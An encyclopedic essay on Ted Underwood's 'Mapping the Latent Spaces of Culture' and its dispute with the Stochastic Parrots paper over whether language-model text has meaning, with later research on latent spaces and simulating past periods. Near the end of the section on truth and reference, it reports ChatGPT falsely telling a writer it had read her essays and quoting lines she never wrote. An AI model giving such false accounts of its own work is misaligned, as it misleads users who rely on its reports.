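# Ted Underwood's "Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture" and the Stochastic Parrots Debate

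## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the occasion for Underwood's reply

*Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture* is an essay of about 2,000 words that Ted Underwood, a literary historian at the University of Illinois, posted on his blog on 21 October 2021. It replies to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models. Bender and her co-authors held that such models produce fluent text without access to meaning. Underwood agreed with them that the models are dangerous but thought they had mistaken what the models represent. He proposed treating a language model as a model of culture, one that represents shared practices such as styles and genres rather than one person's mind. The "latent spaces" of his title are the many-dimensional numerical spaces in which models place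 texts or images as points. These spaces also contain points that match nothing in the training data.

### Language models in 2020 and 2021

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text, its training corpus, to predict which words come next. During training, the program receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the real text gets a higher probability. This happens billions of times. Nobody labels the text or writes grammar rules. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

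The best-known model of the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, and well over half of its training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Unlike later chatbots, GPT-3 continued whatever text a user supplied, so users got it to do a task by writing an instruction or a few worked examples. One test required it to guess the last word of a passage, which depended on reading the whole paragraph. GPT-3 was first shown several examples, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", with "Bob" as the missing word. It then gave the right word for 86.4% of the passages, compared with a previous best of 68%. It could also translate, answer trivia questions and write short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human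 ones.

In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained their model somewhat differently, hiding 15% of the tokens in each passage and having it recover them from the words on both sides. Their corpus was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. BERT was better suited to sorting and analysing text than to writing it, and users adapted it to each task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. By late 2019 Google was using it in its search engine.

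### The argument of the paper

Bender and colleagues count both designs as language models, since both learn by predicting strings of text. They asked how big is too big. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters, and Google's Switch-C, released in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion. The paper reviews earlier research on the harm and expense of this growth and who bore them, and reports no new experiments.

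Bender and colleagues take their energy figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it is not typical. An ordinary training run for the smaller BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The argument about fairness depends less on the exact figure. Bender and colleagues ask whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High costs also keep poorer institutions out of the research.

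In the longest part of their case, Bender and colleagues argue that training data drawn from the web does not represent everyone, because views drop out at each stage of building it. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI then filtered the web text for GPT-3 by its similarity to that earlier corpus. The makers of another large corpus removed every page containing any of about 400 listed words, mostly about sex, and so also lost pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the data than in the population.

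The Reddit survey supports this only indirectly, since it describes the people who posted links and not the pages they linked to. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites more direct evidence from Gehman and colleagues, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

Size causes two further problems. Social movements change how people speak, but a corpus doesn't change after it is collected, and retraining a model is too expensive to do often. "Stochastic Parrots" calls the result "value-lock", in which technology built on the model keeps older and less inclusive usage in circulation. It also warns of "documentation debt", which builds up when a corpus is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without knowing what is in the data, nobody can trace a harm to its source or answer for it.

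The paper next makes the claim that Underwood disputed. Researchers were spending much of their time getting models to score well on tests of language understanding, and Bender and colleagues consider this effort misdirected for two reasons. The first is experimental. When researchers removed accidental clues from some of the test questions, they found that the models had been relying on those clues. The second is theoretical and comes from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. The argument is that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning, and that training text contains only the forms, so models trained on it "do not have access to meaning". This argument is much more ambitious than the experiments, which bear on particular tests and models. If it is right, no amount of extra text would give a model access to meaning.

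Why, then, does the output read so well? The authors' answer is that readers supply the sense themselves. People who talk to each other share common ground, keep track of each other's state of mind and have communicative intent, something they mean to get across. Readers assume all of this whenever they meet fluent prose, including prose that a machine has produced. This is the setting for the paper's famous definition. A language model, the authors write, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. It goes by how probable each combination is, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by probability.)

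Many of the harms the paper describes depend on this readiness to believe that a person wrote the words. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Extremist groups could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with invented sympathisers. Other harms don't depend on this belief. Models can repeat slurs and stereotypes, for instance, and an attacker can extract personal information from them.

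The paper's recommendations are mostly about planning. Bender and colleagues want researchers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost before starting, and to collect only as much data as they can afford to document. They suggest "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and they want developers to consult the people a system may hurt. They also ask for research that does not depend on ever larger models. They use their strongest language about imitating people, calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". They say developers need to understand the effects of such work in advance.

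### The departures from Google

The paper is famous partly because of what happened before it appeared. Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Gebru wrote to Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in September 2020 to ask if Bender had published anything on the ethics of the new language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to work on the subject together. In November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names from it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google would disclose who had reviewed the work and make the review process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after she had time to settle her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company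 of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer, objected to the second email and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru announced her exit on 2 December.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's version in an email to staff, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and that Google had accepted "her decision to resign". "I hadn't resigned", Gebru said, as quoted in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*. She said she had asked for conditions and meant to continue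 the discussion after her holiday.

The two sides agree that Gebru named conditions and raised the possibility of leaving, but disagree on whether that was a resignation. Kacholia's message counts against Google on this point, since she wrote that the employment should end "faster than your email reflects", which means Google chose the date. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest.

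Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. She had been searching her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. In a statement printed in Axios's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of several violations of its conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The paper came out in March with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, seven people wrote it, but an employer had required some of them to remove their names.

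### Underwood and the Princeton roundtable

Underwood came to this dispute from literary history. He is a professor of information sciences and of English, and according to his University of Illinois profile, *Ted Underwood*, he wrote two books on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century literature by conventional methods before turning to large digital libraries. He has since used machine learning to trace how detective fiction and science fiction became distinct genres, and how gender assumptions in the portrayal of characters have shifted since 1780. He argues for this kind of work in his third book, *Distant Horizons*. Digital libraries let historians survey hundreds of thousands of volumes across several centuries, according to the University of Illinois (2019) announcement of the book. Because he already used statistical models to study genres, he had little reason to be shocked that a program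 worked by picking up patterns from old text.

Underwood wrote the essay for an online roundtable on 26 October 2021, which the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton advertised as *Machine Predictions and Synthetic Text*. Digital humanities is the study of literature, history and culture with computational methods, and the organisers thought that scholars in the field had barely begun to discuss the Parrots paper. They asked three scholars for position papers: Underwood, Gimena del Rio Riande, who wrote about models for Spanish, and Lauren Klein, who asked whether scholars should refuse the technology. They invited two of the paper's authors, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, to respond. The organisers were sympathetic to the paper, and Toma Tasovac and Natalia Ermolaev recall in *Parrots* (2022) that most of them "nodded vigorously" while reading it. Underwood, too, praised the "tenacity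 and courage" that publishing it had required, but he criticised one of its premises with McMillan-Major and Mitchell present.

### Two versions of the essay

Underwood's blog post was the long version of a five-minute talk. *Startwords*, the research periodical of the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, published a revised version on 1 August 2022 (*Announcing Issue 3 of Startwords*, 2022). The argument is the same in both, but Underwood softened two of his warnings. He had agreed on the blog that the trajectory of recent research "is dangerous", which he changed to "has risks". He had also feared that deepfakes, meaning convincing fabricated media, could create sealed-off subcultures and beliefs that are "impossible to contest", and he changed this to "difficult to contest".

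These changes do not show much of a retreat. Both versions contain the sentence in which Underwood agrees with the paper's authors that neural language models "are dangerous", and in both he compares the models to movable type, whose consequences, he notes, included centuries of religious war. The second change seems to correct an overstatement, since few beliefs are literally impossible to contest.

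The other revisions are mostly practical. Underwood added section headings and explained more of the technical terms. He also changed his advice on how universities might afford models that represent many perspectives. The blog post recommends lighter-weight models as one solution. The *Startwords* text replaces that suggestion with a newer idea, separating the language model from a database of knowledge about the world. Scholars could then edit the database to fit a period or a set of sources without paying to train a new model.

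### What Underwood accepted and what he rejected

Underwood accepts much of the paper. He agrees that language models carry social risks, that they will never be free of omission and bias, and that researchers need to know which texts shape a given response. He shares the worry that a few large companies will control the technology. He also concedes that the models of 2021 did not represent purposes of their own or a listener's state of mind. He mostly avoids taking a position on energy. In a note, he admits that he is not fully informed about efforts to reduce the models' energy use, and he argues that comparing one user's carbon footprint with another's distracts from the cause of renewable energy.

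Underwood rejects the step from missing intention to missing meaning, which he thinks rests on too narrow an idea of meaning. He also rejects the picture of a language model as a failed imitation of an individual speaker, and with it the charge that the research is misdirected. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" treats the illusion of meaning as a main source of harm, but most of its warnings hold even if Underwood is right. Its complaints about cost and undocumented data do not depend on any theory of meaning, and neither does its point that nobody is accountable for what a machine writes. Underwood objects that critics who insist the models are meaningless will underestimate what people can do with them.

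## Can a text have meaning that no one intended?

Underwood's disagreement with the paper comes down to one short argument:

1. Meaning passes between individuals and depends on communicative intent.
2. A language model has no communicative intent.
3. Therefore a model's text has no meaning, apart from what readers project onto it.

Bender and colleagues base the first premise on research into conversation and extend it to writing. A reader who has never met the writer still forms a rough idea of who the writer is and what knowledge they share, and interprets the words accordingly. Bender and colleagues support the second premise by pointing to the training data, which "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

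### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) had worked out the underlying distinction between form and meaning a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation, M, made up of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. "It's cold in here" has one conventional meaning in English, but a speaker may say it to get someone to close a window. Bender and Koller argue that a program trained only on expressions can learn neither relation, since both connect language to things outside it.

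They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at spotting statistical patterns, but knows no English and has never seen anything on land. In time O learns to predict how B will answer A. Then, out of loneliness, O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

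O manages small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon with them. O has nothing useful to send. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a version of this plea.

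The story combines a claim about learning with a claim about readers. The first is that text alone cannot teach anyone what words refer to. Bender and Koller predicted from this that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They thought the amount of text would make no difference, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This step is weak because O could also generalise from text, including the great deal that people have written about sticks and bears, and nobody knew in 2020 how well that would work.

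Bender and Koller claim that the reader, A, does all the work of making sense of O's messages. But in explaining this, they write that A builds "the conventional meaning English associates with O's utterances". So the messages have a conventional meaning, even if O doesn't know it. By Bender and Koller's own definitions, a text can have a meaning in English without any intent behind it. "Stochastic Parrots" mostly overlooks this distinction, and warns that people "impute meaning where there is none".

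### Underwood's reply

Underwood accepts the second premise, at least for the models of 2021, but disputes the first. He points out that historians rarely have access to anyone's mind. They work from texts and other traces, and they are used to finding meaning in things that never had a single author with a clear purpose, such as genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs, ruins and political trends. He thinks historians would find little meaning in the past if they could find it only in intentional communication.

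He adds that even when a work has a known author, scholars don't confine its meaning to the author's plan. Their debates often depend more on its connections to books published a century earlier or later. In a note he quotes the French critic Roland Barthes, from "The Death of the Author": "It is language which speaks, not the author." Underwood therefore isn't troubled that a model stitches together bits of language from old texts. He writes that historians often do the same, "and we could use help".

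These examples show that meaning can go beyond what any one person intended, but not that it can arise where nobody intended anything. No one designed a nursery rhyme as a whole, but everyone who sang it meant to sing it, and a genre consists of books that people wrote on purpose. In the slides for a conference talk, Bender (2024) quotes the philosopher Paul Ricœur's similar claim that in a written text the tie between speaker and discourse "is not abolished, but distended and complicated". Underwood could answer that a model is much like the rhyme, since its corpus also consists of sentences that people meant.

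Underwood also uses "meaning" in a different sense from Bender and colleagues. When a historian says that the Victorian taste for ghost stories meant something, the meaning is what the pattern reveals about a society, and no single story has to state it. Bender and colleagues are talking about what one person tells another. A model's text could easily have the first kind of meaning without the second. Underwood therefore doesn't refute their argument as they define their terms, and both sides can be right. But he does have a good case against the broader claim that the text is meaningless.

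Bender and colleagues rely on something like collective meaning when they discuss bias. One of their examples is calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", which they think reflects a worldview in which the sexism is normal. If a model produces the word, nobody intended to express that worldview on that occasion, yet Bender and colleagues still find it in the text. They could reply that readers project it onto the text. But then readers would have to project much the same thing, and a shared habit of reading a word the same way is close to what linguists mean by a convention.

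### Truth, reference and responsibility

Collective meaning leaves out much of what matters to someone using a chatbot. A historian can learn a lot about medieval monks from a charter they forged, but a court needs to know whether the king granted the land. Genres and motifs are neither true nor false. A text can be true or refer to anything only if its sentences have literal meaning, and philosophers have since argued over whether a model's sentences do.

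Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the philosophical defence that "Stochastic Parrots" only sketches. They imagine a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Her intention must therefore help determine what the sentence meant.

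Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to pronouns and words like "tall", and then to language in general. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply. Since a model has no intentions, nothing settles what its sentences mean. Readers give them an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as a walker might with an ant's trail that happened to look like a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain real knowledge this way.

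Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots seem to lack communicative intentions but deny that meaningful language requires them. In one of their cases, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then carries out a test on a patient. The doctor never meant to tell the nurse anything, but it would be bizarre to say the nurse only imagined that the sentence had a meaning. Similarly, someone who says "tennis bat" while trying to say "tennis racket" has still said "bat". Stone and Stojnić hold that something is a particular word because of the process that produced it and a causal history linking it to earlier uses. They argue that a model's output can meet this standard, while an ant's trail does not.

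The doctor example isn't decisive, because the doctor did mean those words for someone. A photocopier is a more useful comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the machine preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that models do this. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the word statistics were the same, the model would be the same too, so they conclude that it cannot be responding to meaning. But a photocopier would also print the same marks in that world, and its copies would still mean whatever the originals meant. The important difference is that a model recombines its sources. Stone and Stojnić seem to have the better case for ordinary sentences, whose words keep their usual connections.

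They also point out that critics need literal meaning to say what chatbots get wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, but it had not retrieved the essays. Anyone who calls those statements false has already given them their ordinary meaning. Chatbots' successes also depend on literal meaning. When the columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 for a children's camp, it listed almost a dozen real ones, and he enrolled his children in one. The names referred to actual camps well enough for him to act on them.

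How a model's words come to refer to anything is less clear. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes a word's inferential meaning, its role in reasoning, from its referential meaning, its link to things in the world. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature on which kinds of meaning models have and why, and argues for a sixth, that models have both.

None of this establishes who is responsible when a chatbot's sentence is false. Bender and colleagues touch on the question in a footnote, where they distinguish communicative intent from software that merely steers a model's output towards a topic or style. They suggest that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system or the organisation deploying it is accountable for the truth of the output. This seems a better test of responsibility than of meaning. A bank can be responsible for a form letter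 that no employee has read, and customers can understand the letter without knowing who is responsible for it.

### "The Empirical Triumph of Theory"

In June 2023 the journal *Critical Inquiry* hosted *Again Theory* (2023), a forum on its blog about language, meaning and intent. Underwood (2023) used the occasion to put his case more boldly in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*. He imagined a graduate student who dozed off in 1982 and slept for forty years. On waking, he wrote, the student might take language models for a triumph of cultural theory. Linguists, critics and anthropologists had argued for much of the twentieth century that language is a system that shapes what people can think, and not only a tool for expressing thoughts they already have.

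Underwood names three main forerunners. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished *langue*, the shared system of a language, from *parole*, the particular things people say with it. Underwood thinks every prompt to a model makes that distinction concrete. The philosopher Michel Foucault treated discourse as a system that determines what people can say and what kind of speaker can say it, and he thought the unified subject behind it was an illusion. Barthes described writing as a space in which many earlier writings, "none of them original, blend and clash". Underwood finds it ironic that humanists trained on Foucault rallied around "Stochastic Parrots", and so opposed a theory their own disciplines invented.

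He also denies that these theorists were merely echoing computer science. Some of them followed it closely, and the linguist Roman Jakobson visited Bell Labs. But computer scientists had treated intelligence as an attribute of individual minds since the 1950s, and many were disappointed when the new models imitated large bodies of writing instead.

"Empirical triumph" is nonetheless too strong. As these theorists might have expected, the success of language models shows that a program can learn much of what competent writing requires from regularities in older writing. It doesn't show that those regularities arose without anyone's intentions. Bender and Koller describe whatever the octopus learned as "a reflection of A and B's communicative intents", and the models' success fits that description as well as it fits the theorists' view.

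The forum started from "Against Theory", a 1982 essay by the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. They held that a text's meaning is "simply identical to the author's intended meaning". Their best-known example, which Katz recalls in *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), is a poem that a wave leaves on a beach by accident. In their view, if nobody wrote the poem, the marks only resemble words.

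Underwood argues that Knapp and Michaels are closer to Barthes than to Bender and colleagues, whom they seem to support. Bender and colleagues want to ground the meaning of words in intent, which makes sense only if meaning and intent are separate. Knapp and Michaels deny that they are, and therefore consider the project incoherent. This difference is real, but it doesn't help Underwood's case for machine text, because Knapp and Michaels's position is harsher than that of "Stochastic Parrots". As Katz explains, their position implies that a chatbot's output is not really text at all, and that people who find meaning in it are deluded.

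Underwood makes one substantial concession to the other side. He writes that if authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, predicting the next word would have been enough training. But OpenAI had to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to treat a prompt as a request to answer and not just as text to continue. Models perform better when they can distinguish their own words from the user's. Underwood concludes that even language models have to make inferences about speakers and intentions. He compares the result to Foucault's "author-function", the role that the idea of an author plays in how people read and classify texts.

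Instruction tuning brought back something like an author, but having a speaker's role is not the same as intending to communicate. It is unclear whether a chatbot means what it says. Stone and Stojnić note that chatbot training rewards text that human raters prefer, which need not involve commitment to any particular claim. They imagine a reward that favours the word "yes". A user who suggested the wrong answer to a question would then get a reply that began with "Yes" and went on to give the right answer.

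### What the models of 2026 change

Models have become far more capable since either side wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes tasks that take a skilled person an hour about half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks in its original measure took people eight hours or less. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In September, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

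"Misdirected research effort" now looks wrong as a technical forecast, since work on ever larger models led to systems that solve major problems in mathematics. But Bender and colleagues were also making a point about opportunity cost, because the effort could have gone into carefully curated data and a broader set of languages. What those alternatives would have achieved can't be inferred from the success of large models.

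The case against Bender and Koller's claim about learning is less direct. Developers now train models with human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, as well as to predict text. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form, such as computer code that comes with tests pairing inputs with expected outputs. A 2026 model therefore learns from more kinds of data than the octopus, which saw only messages.

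Underwood wrote in 2021 that models "don't yet represent their own communicative goals or an interlocutor's state of mind". His cautious "yet" has helped him, because a system that works through a day-long task has to keep track of a goal in some practical sense, and often of what its user wants. It is harder to say whether the system has communicative intent. Philosophers who follow Paul Grice require a speaker to intend a change in the listener's mind, and to intend it to happen through the listener recognizing that very intention. Stone and Stojnić consider retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and "agentic" processing, and conclude that these additions make such intentions harder to attribute, because they obscure how the system makes its choices. This is more a reason to doubt our knowledge of the systems than evidence that the intentions are absent. If they are present, the second premise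 fails, and so does part of Underwood's case for thinking about culture instead of minds.

Underwood's doubt about modelling intelligence has held up least well. It was "not entirely clear" to him what people would gain from it, since the planet already had more than seven billion intelligences. The Navier–Stokes result is one gain, on a problem that the many excellent mathematicians among those billions had left open. The agents did draw on a mathematical culture that people had built up over centuries, as Underwood could point out, but human mathematicians draw on it too.

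Performance alone cannot settle what "meaning" means. In 2020, researchers were building translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. Anyone who defines meaning by intent can likewise say that producing a proof might not require understanding. A computer can check every step of the Navier–Stokes solution whether or not anyone meant it, although people still have to judge whether the formal statement it proves matches the question they were asking.

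## How a model can map a culture, and what Underwood feared from it

Underwood's idea that a language model represents a culture rather than a mind is easiest to see with pictures. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Students and hobbyists soon connected it to programs that generate images. CLIP scored each picture against the user's prompt, and the software repeatedly altered the picture to raise the score. Users found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a prompt gave their pictures a consistent, cartoonish look. Unreal Engine is software for building video games, and many game screenshots on the web have its name in their captions. As Underwood points out, the effect has nothing to do with the dictionary meaning of "unreal". It came from the way people captioned screenshots, though they weren't trying to define a style.

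### Captions as coordinates

CLIP converts every caption and every image into a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as the coordinates of a point. Captions and images share one latent space, so the program can compare a phrase with a picture directly. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction from the origin. For vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

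We find a · b by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Here is an invented example with only two axes, "photo" and "game render". Suppose the prompt "a castle" sits at (1, 1), a photograph of a castle at (1, 0.1) and a castle from a game at (0.1, 1). The prompt scores 0.77 against both pictures. If adding "Unreal Engine" moves the prompt to (0.2, 1), its score falls to 0.29 against the photograph and rises to 1.00, after rounding, against the game castle. Software that keeps altering a picture to raise its score will now push it towards the game castle. The real CLIP has hundreds of dimensions, which come from its training, and few of them have a simple name.

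Most points in a space like this match no existing picture. Underwood calls the images that people generated from them "postcards from an unmapped latent space". He thought the pictures of 2021 were too glitchy to impress most people as art, but a postcard only has to suggest a larger region that looks fun to explore. That region is a visual culture, and the artists were looking for combinations of theme and style that could have occurred in it but never did. Underwood made one of these images himself by asking for a clockwork angel flying over a rocky coast on Kodak Portra film.

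Underwood had tried out the idea in an earlier 2021 blog post, *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning*. One of his examples was an experiment by the artist Mario Klingemann, who had GPT-3 write about Twitter in the style of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome. Underwood contrasted this with a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach bananas. The chimpanzee has goals and plans, as people do, and GPT-3 by itself had neither. But he thought it "bizarrely parochial" to find the bananas more interesting than the imitation of Jerome. He suggested replacing the robots of science fiction with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of endless unread books, which he described as an extrapolation of human culture.

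Underwood uses "latent space" more loosely for text than for pictures. GPT-3 also turns words into vectors, but the "space" of everything Jerome might have written is a vast set of possible texts, some more probable than others. In both cases, he claims that people can use a model to learn about works that a culture could have produced but didn't. That is much harder to check than a claim about works that exist.

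### Is culture a space?

A note in Underwood's essay refers readers to a sceptical history of the metaphor by the anthropologist Nick Seaver. Seaver had already criticised the metaphor in *Parks and Recommendation* (2015), after several years of fieldwork among American developers of music recommendation systems. The developers talked about a "music space" in which similar songs lie close together. Seaver argues that this sounds neutral but depends on "effectively arbitrary choices", which reflect the engineers' own interpretations of music. The head of Google Music compared his staff to park rangers, who maintain the paths and let visitors wander but still guide them, though visitors "might not feel our hand on their backs".

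CLIP's map of culture also depends on its training data. The model associates "Unreal Engine" with a visual style only because OpenAI trained it on captioned images from the web, where gamers post screenshots. A model trained on museum catalogues would have placed the phrase elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who mistakes a map of one corpus for a map of culture in general, but not a serious one for Underwood, who wants models of particular cultures and expects them to be biased.

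Chang and DeDeo (2020), in *Divergence and the Complexity of Difference in Text and Culture*, object on mathematical grounds that distance can capture only some of the ways in which documents differ. They recommend a more general concept, divergence. Unlike a distance, a divergence from A to B can differ from the divergence from B to A. The best-known one, Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra surprise of a reader who expects one mix of material and meets another. In an invented example, a newspaper is half politics and half sport, and a magazine is 90% politics and 10% sport. A reader used to the magazine who picks up the newspaper gets 0.74 bits of extra surprise per item, while a reader going the other way gets 0.53. Cosine similarity is 0.78 in both directions.

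In *Can We Map Culture?*, Underwood and So (2021) tested whether this matters in practice by comparing ordinary distance measures with several proposed alternatives, using evidence from human behaviour as the standard. They could sometimes improve on distance, but found no evidence that the information-theoretic measures were generally better for cultural questions. So distance seems to be a reasonable approximation for comparing works that exist. The result is much weaker evidence about the spaces between those works. Two novels can be the right distance apart on a map even if the point halfway between them is a book that nobody in that culture would have written or wanted to read.

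### Many biased models

Underwood's research proposal follows from his wish to model particular cultures. A company that puts a language model into web search needs a single picture of the world that very different audiences will accept. Historians don't need one, because their sources are partisan and they usually compare perspectives. For them, bias in the data is a reason to assemble more corpora and train more models, each with a different bias.

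Social scientists were already doing this with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word a fixed vector. In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, Nelson and Einhorn describe a 2021 study in which Nelson, a sociologist, trained one on narratives from the nineteenth-century American South. In the model, both Black and white women were closer than men to the language of home. But Black women were closer than white women to the language of the economy, and white women were closer to that of high culture. Since Nelson knew exactly which texts the model was trained on, she knew whose associations she was measuring.

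Training many large models is expensive, so Underwood also suggested building one model that could distinguish between perspectives. Researchers had begun attaching a date to each training text so that a model would answer differently for different years. He thought they could do the same with nationality or place of publication. In the *Startwords* version, he added another suggestion, the editable database of knowledge.

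### Models of the past

Four years later, Underwood tested how well a modern model could reproduce the perspective of an earlier period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They also trained a small model, GPT-1914, entirely on books from 1880 to 1914, at a cost of about $1,440. A separate program then estimated the date of each continuation from its style.

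They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare the dates guessed for machine text with those guessed for real text. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and most of its continuations read like twenty-first-century prose. Showing it twenty period passages instead of one made the score slightly worse, at 0.350. Fine-tuning worked far better. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scored 0.002 after further training on about 2,000 period examples.

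The dating program probably relied on fairly coarse clues, so Underwood and his co-authors turned to human experts. They picked 250 passages on subjects now understood differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus and now know to be a vitamin deficiency. Another described a colourful sunrise on the moon, written before anyone had seen photographs from a world without air. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had the models answer it. In one test, experts judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. In the other, they had to pick out the real passage from among three machine answers.

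| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | not tested | 56% |

The first test was unsatisfactory because the experts found it hard, often had to look things up, and agreed with each other only moderately. The second gave a clearer result. Experts picked the real passage 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so fine-tuning had not removed the anachronism. In the other 44% of cases, they had usually mistaken the fine-tuned model's passage for the real one. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require models trained on period text from the start. The moon passage also suggests a limit to the editable database, since replacing modern facts with those of 1913 would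 not by itself enable a model to predict what a writer of 1913 would have imagined.

Nelson and Einhorn think the growth of language models has made the problem worse. A model trained on one community's writing had a recognisable point of view, but the large commercial models merge writing from many communities and centuries. When researchers ask these models to answer surveys as members of different groups, the answers vary less than real people's do. Nelson and Einhorn worry that this may result from scale. They cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", according to which models trained on ever broader data converge on similar internal pictures of the world.

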